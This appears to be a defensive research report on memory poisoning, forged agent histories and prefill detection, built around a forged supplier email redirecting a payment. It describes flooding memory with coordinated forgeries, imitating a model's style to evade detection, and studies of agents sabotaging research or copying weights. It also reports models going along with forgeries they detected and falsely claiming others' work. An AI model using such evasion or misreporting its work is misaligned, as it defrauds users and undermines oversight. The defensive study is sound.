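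### Copies and coordinated falsehoods

Copies of one false claim can outvote a true one. Suppose the forged Harlow email has produced a memory note, a summary and an entry in a shared supplier list. The agent then finds three items that list 9902 and one that lists 4417, so a vote would choose the forger's number. Ouyang and Hou point out that nobody can tell such a summary from a harmless one by its content, because a model did write it from the material in its context.

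If the harness has kept provenance labels, it can correct the count by grouping the items by original source and giving each source one vote. This reduces the forger's three votes to one and leaves a tie, which fairly reflects the evidence and is a reason to phone Harlow.

An attacker can get around this by using several accounts or websites, so that each false item seems to have its own source. Karamchandani and colleagues report that A-MemGuard works against small numbers of forged entries but fails when an attacker floods the memory with forged entries that agree with each other. The forged entries then become the consensus, and the system may treat the genuine ones as anomalies.

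Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that such coordinated attacks still show up in metadata, which defences that read only the content overlook. Forty notes about Harlow from accounts opened on the same day would be suspicious even if each note looked reasonable. But a real event can also cause many similar notes at once, for example when a supplier writes to all its customers about a new bank.

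### Checkers that are also models

A checker that reads prose is usually a language model, so it can misread a passage or follow an injected instruction, just as the agent can. Wei and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, in which a model reads the retrieved memories and removes anything manipulative. The attack still succeeded every time in three of the four health-record set-ups. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses two newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in the same role. This kind of checker passes a rewritten version of the memories to the agent, so it can also introduce mistakes, such as a wrong digit in an account number. A checker that returns only a verdict and the identifiers of the conflicting claims is safer.

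The harness also needs a rule for when the checker fails. In *MemForm*'s version of A-MemGuard, a record skips validation if the model's output is still unreadable after one attempt to repair it. This keeps an experiment running, but an attacker could try to exploit it by writing a note that confuses the checker. For a payment, the harness should treat an unreadable verdict as a conflict.

Salas found that a model's review of its own work did not replace an outside check. In his vendor tests, the small model Phi-4 reviewed its plan against a checklist, and the plan was correct in every run. But the agent then accepted its own claim to have completed a task, even though the required evidence was missing. In another test, Phi-4 had to apply a set of policies that lacked a required type. It never asked for help in 12 runs, while a fixed rule that checked for the missing type sent all 12 to a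 person.

Fixed rules can't settle conflicts that depend on interpretation, and models may not settle them well either. When Salas gave a model sets of conflicting policies, it reached exactly the right decision in 27 of 60 cases with the policies arranged as a network and in 21 of 60 with a plain list. That difference could easily be due to chance. Larger models would probably do better, but a harness should not rely on a model to resolve a conflict just because the model found it.

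### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that one context in 1,000 contains tampered material. The checker catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of clean contexts. Out of 100,000 contexts, 100 are tampered and 99,900 are clean. The checker correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 4,995. The probability that a flagged context is tampered is

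90 / (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%.

More than 98% of the alarms are therefore false, or about 55 for every real one. Catching all 100 tampered contexts instead of 90 would raise the share of real alarms only to about 2%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. For half the alarms to be real, the checker could flag only about one in 1,100 clean contexts.

A company can also use the check only where fraud is more common. If one in 20 requests to change a supplier's account is fraudulent, almost half of the same checker's alarms are correct. Most of the false alarms would come from honest changes of bank, and a phone call to check costs little compared with a payment to the wrong account. In a research task, documents often disagree for good reasons, such as different methods or dates. The agent should report the disagreement to the user, because removing the minority view would make the evidence look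 stronger than it is.

A check's false alarm rate in tests may not hold in real use. Deshmukh and Das criticize earlier memory defences for giving no limit on false alarms that holds after a change of model. Salas had a similar problem with a fixed rule for deciding whether a set of policy documents was complete. The rule raised no false alarms in 120 runs on his own examples. On 30 new sets, which separate AI agents had prepared and reviewed without seeing the rule, it caught all 23 incomplete sets but also blocked all seven complete ones. After a repair, it accepted only three of 20 complete sets. A company should therefore measure how often a check flags the company's ordinary contexts before letting the check stop payments.

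## Whether a model can tell that its own history was altered

An intruder who can edit an agent's session file could insert a turn in which the agent reports that it checked account 9902 against Harlow's records and found it correct. A harness that keeps a digest of the transcript out of the intruder's reach would catch the insertion, but not every harness keeps one. The model reads the whole history on every call, so it could also detect the tampering if it could tell which turns it had written.

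The model has to judge from the text whether its history was altered, because it keeps no memory of earlier calls. Earlier turns that the model did not write have not necessarily been tampered with, since the user may have switched models halfway through the task.

### Prefills and the preference test

A prefill is text placed in the model's own turn that the model did not generate. It can be the opening words of a reply, which the model then continues, or a complete earlier turn. Safety researchers use prefills to put a model in a situation that would rarely arise otherwise. For example, they write the first steps of an act of sabotage as if the agent had taken them, then observe whether it continues. The method assumes that the model treats those steps as its own.

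*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, which runs tests of this kind. The main experiment used 1,527 trivial questions, such as whether the model prefers tea or coffee, and avoided harmful content because a model may reject a harmful turn for its content without noticing that someone else wrote it. The researchers asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those that the model answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5.

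The researchers then inserted text that argued for the option the model did not prefer. They did this in three ways:

- Altered reasoning: the model's reasoning begins to lean towards the wrong option and breaks off in mid-sentence, and the model continues it.
- Altered answer: the first 25 words or so of the reply commit to the wrong option, and the model continues from there.
- Altered past turn: a complete earlier reply chooses the wrong option, and the user then asks for a final answer.

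In the main results, the tested model had written the inserted text itself after being told to argue for the other option, so the style was fairly close to its own.

Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance. A model detects an insertion if it answers "not me" when asked afterwards whether any of its earlier text was inserted. It resists if its final answer differs from the inserted position, whether or not it detects the insertion. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 did one without the other.

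| Alteration | Detected | Detected but went along | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Past turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Both mismatches matter for an agent. If the model resists a forged turn without detecting it, the payment may go to the right account, but the user never learns that someone has been editing the session file. If the model detects the forgery but goes along with it, the money goes to the wrong account even though the model could have warned the user.

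### What a 35% detection rate means

Claude Opus 4.5 never flagged an unaltered history under the standard question. Balanced accuracy combines the two results by averaging the share of altered histories that the model flags and the share of unaltered ones that it clears:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (0.35 + 1.00) = 0.675, or 67.5%.

A model that always answered "me" would score 50%, so 67.5% looks like a modest improvement on guessing, but this average combines very uneven results. The model's reports of alteration are worth taking seriously, but the absence of a report is little evidence that the history is intact, because the model missed about two thirds of the altered histories in its best conditions and 91% of the altered past turns. The forged report about Harlow's records would be an altered past turn.

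The model could also have a small false alarm rate that the test failed to detect. If the unaltered runs covered the same 652 questions, a rate of up to about 0.5% would be compatible with seeing no false alarms. At a rate of 0.5%, if one history in 1,000 were altered, only about 7% of the model's alarms would be correct.

Detection improves greatly with better questions than the standard one, which demanded an immediate answer. With the strongest questioning Wang and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered reasoning. When it could reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on altered reasoning was 96%, which is possible only if it also correctly identified at least 92% of the unaltered responses. Alterations to past turns were harder to detect, at 69% to 72% with the better questions. A question that didn't mention tampering produced worse results than the standard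 one in every condition.

The 95% figure may not hold in a real attack. Anthropic's interface did not let the researchers insert hidden reasoning, so they put the reasoning in the visible reply, after a tag that marks the start of a reasoning block. Claude Opus 4.5 rarely shows such a tag when answering casual questions. The model cited an odd structure, chiefly this tag, in 97% of its explanations for flagging altered reasoning. However, the unaltered responses printed in the paper contain the same kind of block, so the tag alone can't distinguish altered responses from unaltered ones. The model may have used other cues and then given the tag as its reason.

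### Style and preference

Detection and resistance depend most on different features of the inserted text. For Claude Opus 4.5, rewriting the text in another model's style multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, and arguing against the model's preference multiplied them by 1.7. Arguing against the preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, while style had no clear effect on resistance once the analysis accounted for differences between questions.

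Claude Opus 4.5 resisted forged turns more often on questions where its preference was more consistent. A model that prefers tea can fall back on that preference when a forged turn endorses coffee. In the Harlow payment, the model has no settled preference between 4417 and 9902, so it would probably resist a forged account number less often than these results suggest.

A forger can also evade detection by imitating the model. When the researchers used five of Claude Opus 4.5's genuine replies as examples for writing the inserted text, the model's detection rate fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0% and from 9% to 0% in the three conditions. An intruder with the session file would have many genuine replies to imitate.

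Detection rates varied widely among the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89% of altered reasoning and 66% of altered answers, but also lost almost all of this ability when the text imitated its own style. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemma 3 27B, almost never detected anything in the standard test. Some of them detected insertions only when the style was very different. Gemma flagged 1% of insertions written entirely in capitals with rows of exclamation marks, but 96% of those in a babyish internet slang. DeepSeek V3 flagged none of 2,076 insertions in pirate dialect.

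The models resisted altered reasoning more often on more serious subjects, but they were no better at detecting it. On questions about ethics and AI behaviour, Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 86.8% of altered reasoning, up from 48.7%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting alterations fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to guessing. When it objected, it usually blamed the question or treated the inserted text as its own mistake. In one case, the inserted turn was a condemnation of waking a child for school, and the model reversed the verdict and said its first response had been "overthinking it".

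### Coding transcripts and hidden tags

A detector for agents has to work on long transcripts full of tool calls. Wang and colleagues had six models work on 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and then asked each model whether it had written a given transcript. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time. This was correct for other models' transcripts but wrong for most of its own successful ones. A test without its own transcripts would have made Opus 4.6 look like an excellent detector.

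Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if it ended in success. Gemini claimed one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, adding, "I remember the whole thinking process."

The wording of the question also mattered here, but its effect was inconsistent. A detailed explanation of prefills raised Claude Opus 4.6's balanced accuracy on the coding transcripts from 54.3% to 86.3%. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason first lowered its score from 80.0% to 52.2%, although this had helped a lot with the preference questions.

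Inspect, the institute's framework for testing models, which the researchers used, supplied another clue. OpenAI's server gives each message GPT-5.2 writes an identifier, which Inspect saves in a separate field. When Inspect reloaded a saved transcript and sent it to a different provider as plain text, it added the identifier to the end of the message in a coded tag. The tag was visible to the model but not to people reading the transcript in Inspect's viewer. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the messages.

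Removing the tags lowered Claude Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat logs from 34% to 10%. On coding transcripts the rate rose from 43% to 51%, but with only 47 transcripts in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance. The drop on chat logs is harder to explain by chance. Without checking the raw requests, the researchers could have mistaken a formatting fault for self-recognition.

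In a direct comparison, 14 models read the same 198 conversations, with one of the assistant's turns either left alone or replaced. Each model estimated the probability that the turn had been replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, giving a replaced turn a higher estimate than an original one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it was poor at identifying which sentences were not original.

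When the researchers only asked the models to continue a conversation, fewer than 1% of any model's replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation, a passage about a programming tool replaced a turn in a discussion of a painful family matter. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 100% probability of tampering when asked, but ignored the passage when told to continue. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier post by Africa, Souly and colleagues that shares four researchers with the later paper, also found that models detected tampering inconsistently and rarely mentioned it unprompted. A harness therefore has to prompt the model explicitly to get its judgment about tampering.

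### Recognition inside the model

A model may react to foreign text without reporting it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such a reaction in the model's uncertainty about the next token. If the model gives probability pᵥ to each possible token v, its uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ.

The entropy of a model's next-token prediction is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability, and higher when many tokens are plausible. In chat models, it was three to four times lower on text the model had generated itself than on other text. When five models answered the same 20 prompts, each model was most certain while reading its own answers. The effect was nearly absent in models with about two billion parameters and grew with model size. It was absent before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

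This signal could help a defender, because software with access to the model's probabilities could measure it without asking the model anything. G. and Lindsey suggest using the model's sensitivity to prefills as a defence, but they did not measure how many false alarms this would cause. They also did not test contexts like an agent's, which mix the model's own words with emails and files. Low entropy doesn't prove that the model wrote the text. G. and Lindsey cite earlier work in which models acting as judges favoured predictable text regardless of who wrote it, so a short, predictable forgery might look like the model's own writing.

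A model's explicit reports of a prefill can depend on whether the reply matches its stored internal representation of the user's request. In one experiment, the user asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food, and the researchers began its reply with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model usually reported the prefill. The researchers then replaced the stored representation with the one the model would have had if the user had asked for a description of haggis, and the model identified the reply as its own. In all eight subjects tested, the same kind of swap could also make the model deny writing a reply it had written freely, because the topic it had chosen no longer matched the stored request.

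The swap worked even after the reply was complete, just before the verdict, so the model seems to compare its stored plan with the reply only when it needs to answer the question. When the researchers applied only the part of the change that lay in the model's representations of surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same, while the rest of the change had the full effect. Recognition through entropy and recognition through explicit report therefore appear to use separate mechanisms, at least in this one older model. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar in Claude models, which usually denied intending an out-of-place word but said it was intentional after researchers added the matching concept to their earlier internal activity.

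### Self-reports by open-weight models

A model's answer can also depend on what the question implies. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, gave ten open-weight models harmful requests and inserted an opening (a prefill) into their responses that led them to comply. They then asked the models either whether they had meant to say that or whether anyone had tampered with the response. In cases where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, the models on average claimed 25.3% of the prefilled answers as intended.

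A model may also disown answers that nobody has altered, so the 74.7% figure should not be read as a detection rate. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtract the rate at which a model claims prefilled answers as its own from the rate at which it claims its ordinary answers. The largest gap was 74.1 percentage points, for Qwen3-14B. The models with three or four billion parameters had small gaps or claimed the prefilled answers more often than their own.

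Qwen3-14B's gap was zero on the question about tampering because it denied tampering almost every time, with or without a prefill. The same model would therefore look like a good detector or a useless one depending on the question. Training the models to answer the first question correctly widened the gap for every model with at least eight billion parameters but did not improve their answers to the question about tampering.

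The models' explanations suggest that they were often recognizing harm rather than foreign authorship. About half of the Llama models' explanations cited a policy violation, and about half of the Gemma models' cited a failure of their safety systems. When the inserted text was harmless, the gap almost disappeared for the Qwen models but remained for the Gemma models. A forged turn that approves an account number contains nothing obviously harmful, so a detector that relies on harm would miss it. Self-reports are weak evidence in other settings too. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between models' direct statements about how they would behave and what they did.

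The newest models in these experiments are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Later models will not necessarily do better, since Claude Opus 5 did worse than Claude Opus 4.8 in Edelman and colleagues' test of forged roles.

### Tests that use altered histories

A model that recognizes an altered history may change the behaviour that a test is meant to measure. Wang and colleagues examined this using 500 synthetic transcripts of agents doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying their own weights (the files that contain the model). They cut each transcript off partway through the misconduct and let the tested model take the next step. Newer models usually refused to continue. GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku.

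The improvement may come from better safety training or from models noticing that the misconduct wasn't theirs. Claude Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of these transcripts, but the researchers had no genuine examples of the model behaving so badly to use as a control. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned even its own successful coding work, so the 88% figure is hard to interpret.

Suppose a model avoids further misconduct in 90 of 100 runs and answers "not me" in 88. All ten runs in which it continued the misconduct could be among the 12 in which it accepted the history as its own. It would then have behaved well in only two of those 12 runs, and the 90% score would be very weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes the history.

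There is some evidence against that worst case. Models rarely mention tampering unless someone asks, and Llama-3.1-70B made the explicit comparison only when it had to give a verdict. A model that answers "not me" afterwards may not have used that knowledge when it chose its next step. But foreign text also changes a model's uncertainty without any report, so a model that says nothing may still have been affected. Nobody yet knows how much of a good score on such a test comes from recognition.

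Testers should save the exact request that reaches the provider, because a transcript viewer can hide text that the model reads. As controls, they should send the model's own unaltered histories through the same software, including any step that saves and reloads them, so that a formatting fault would affect both altered and unaltered histories. They can also insert text that argues for what the model would have done anyway, which helps separate the effect of inserting text from the effect of what it says.

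Evaluators should report detection in a separate column beside resistance, so that readers can see how the model behaved in the runs it did not flag. They should ask the model about tampering after recording the behaviour of interest, because a warning changes that behaviour. When Wang and colleagues warned Claude Opus 4.5 in advance, its resistance rose by 17 to 45 percentage points. It also abandoned its own earlier answer more often in unaltered conversations with a past turn, with the rate rising from 1% to 12%.

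Testers can make an insertion less noticeable by imitating the model's own replies. In the preference test, this eliminated most explicit detection but reduced resistance by less. A model may therefore keep steering back towards its usual behaviour even when it no longer flags the altered history, so a low detection rate alone does not make the test valid.
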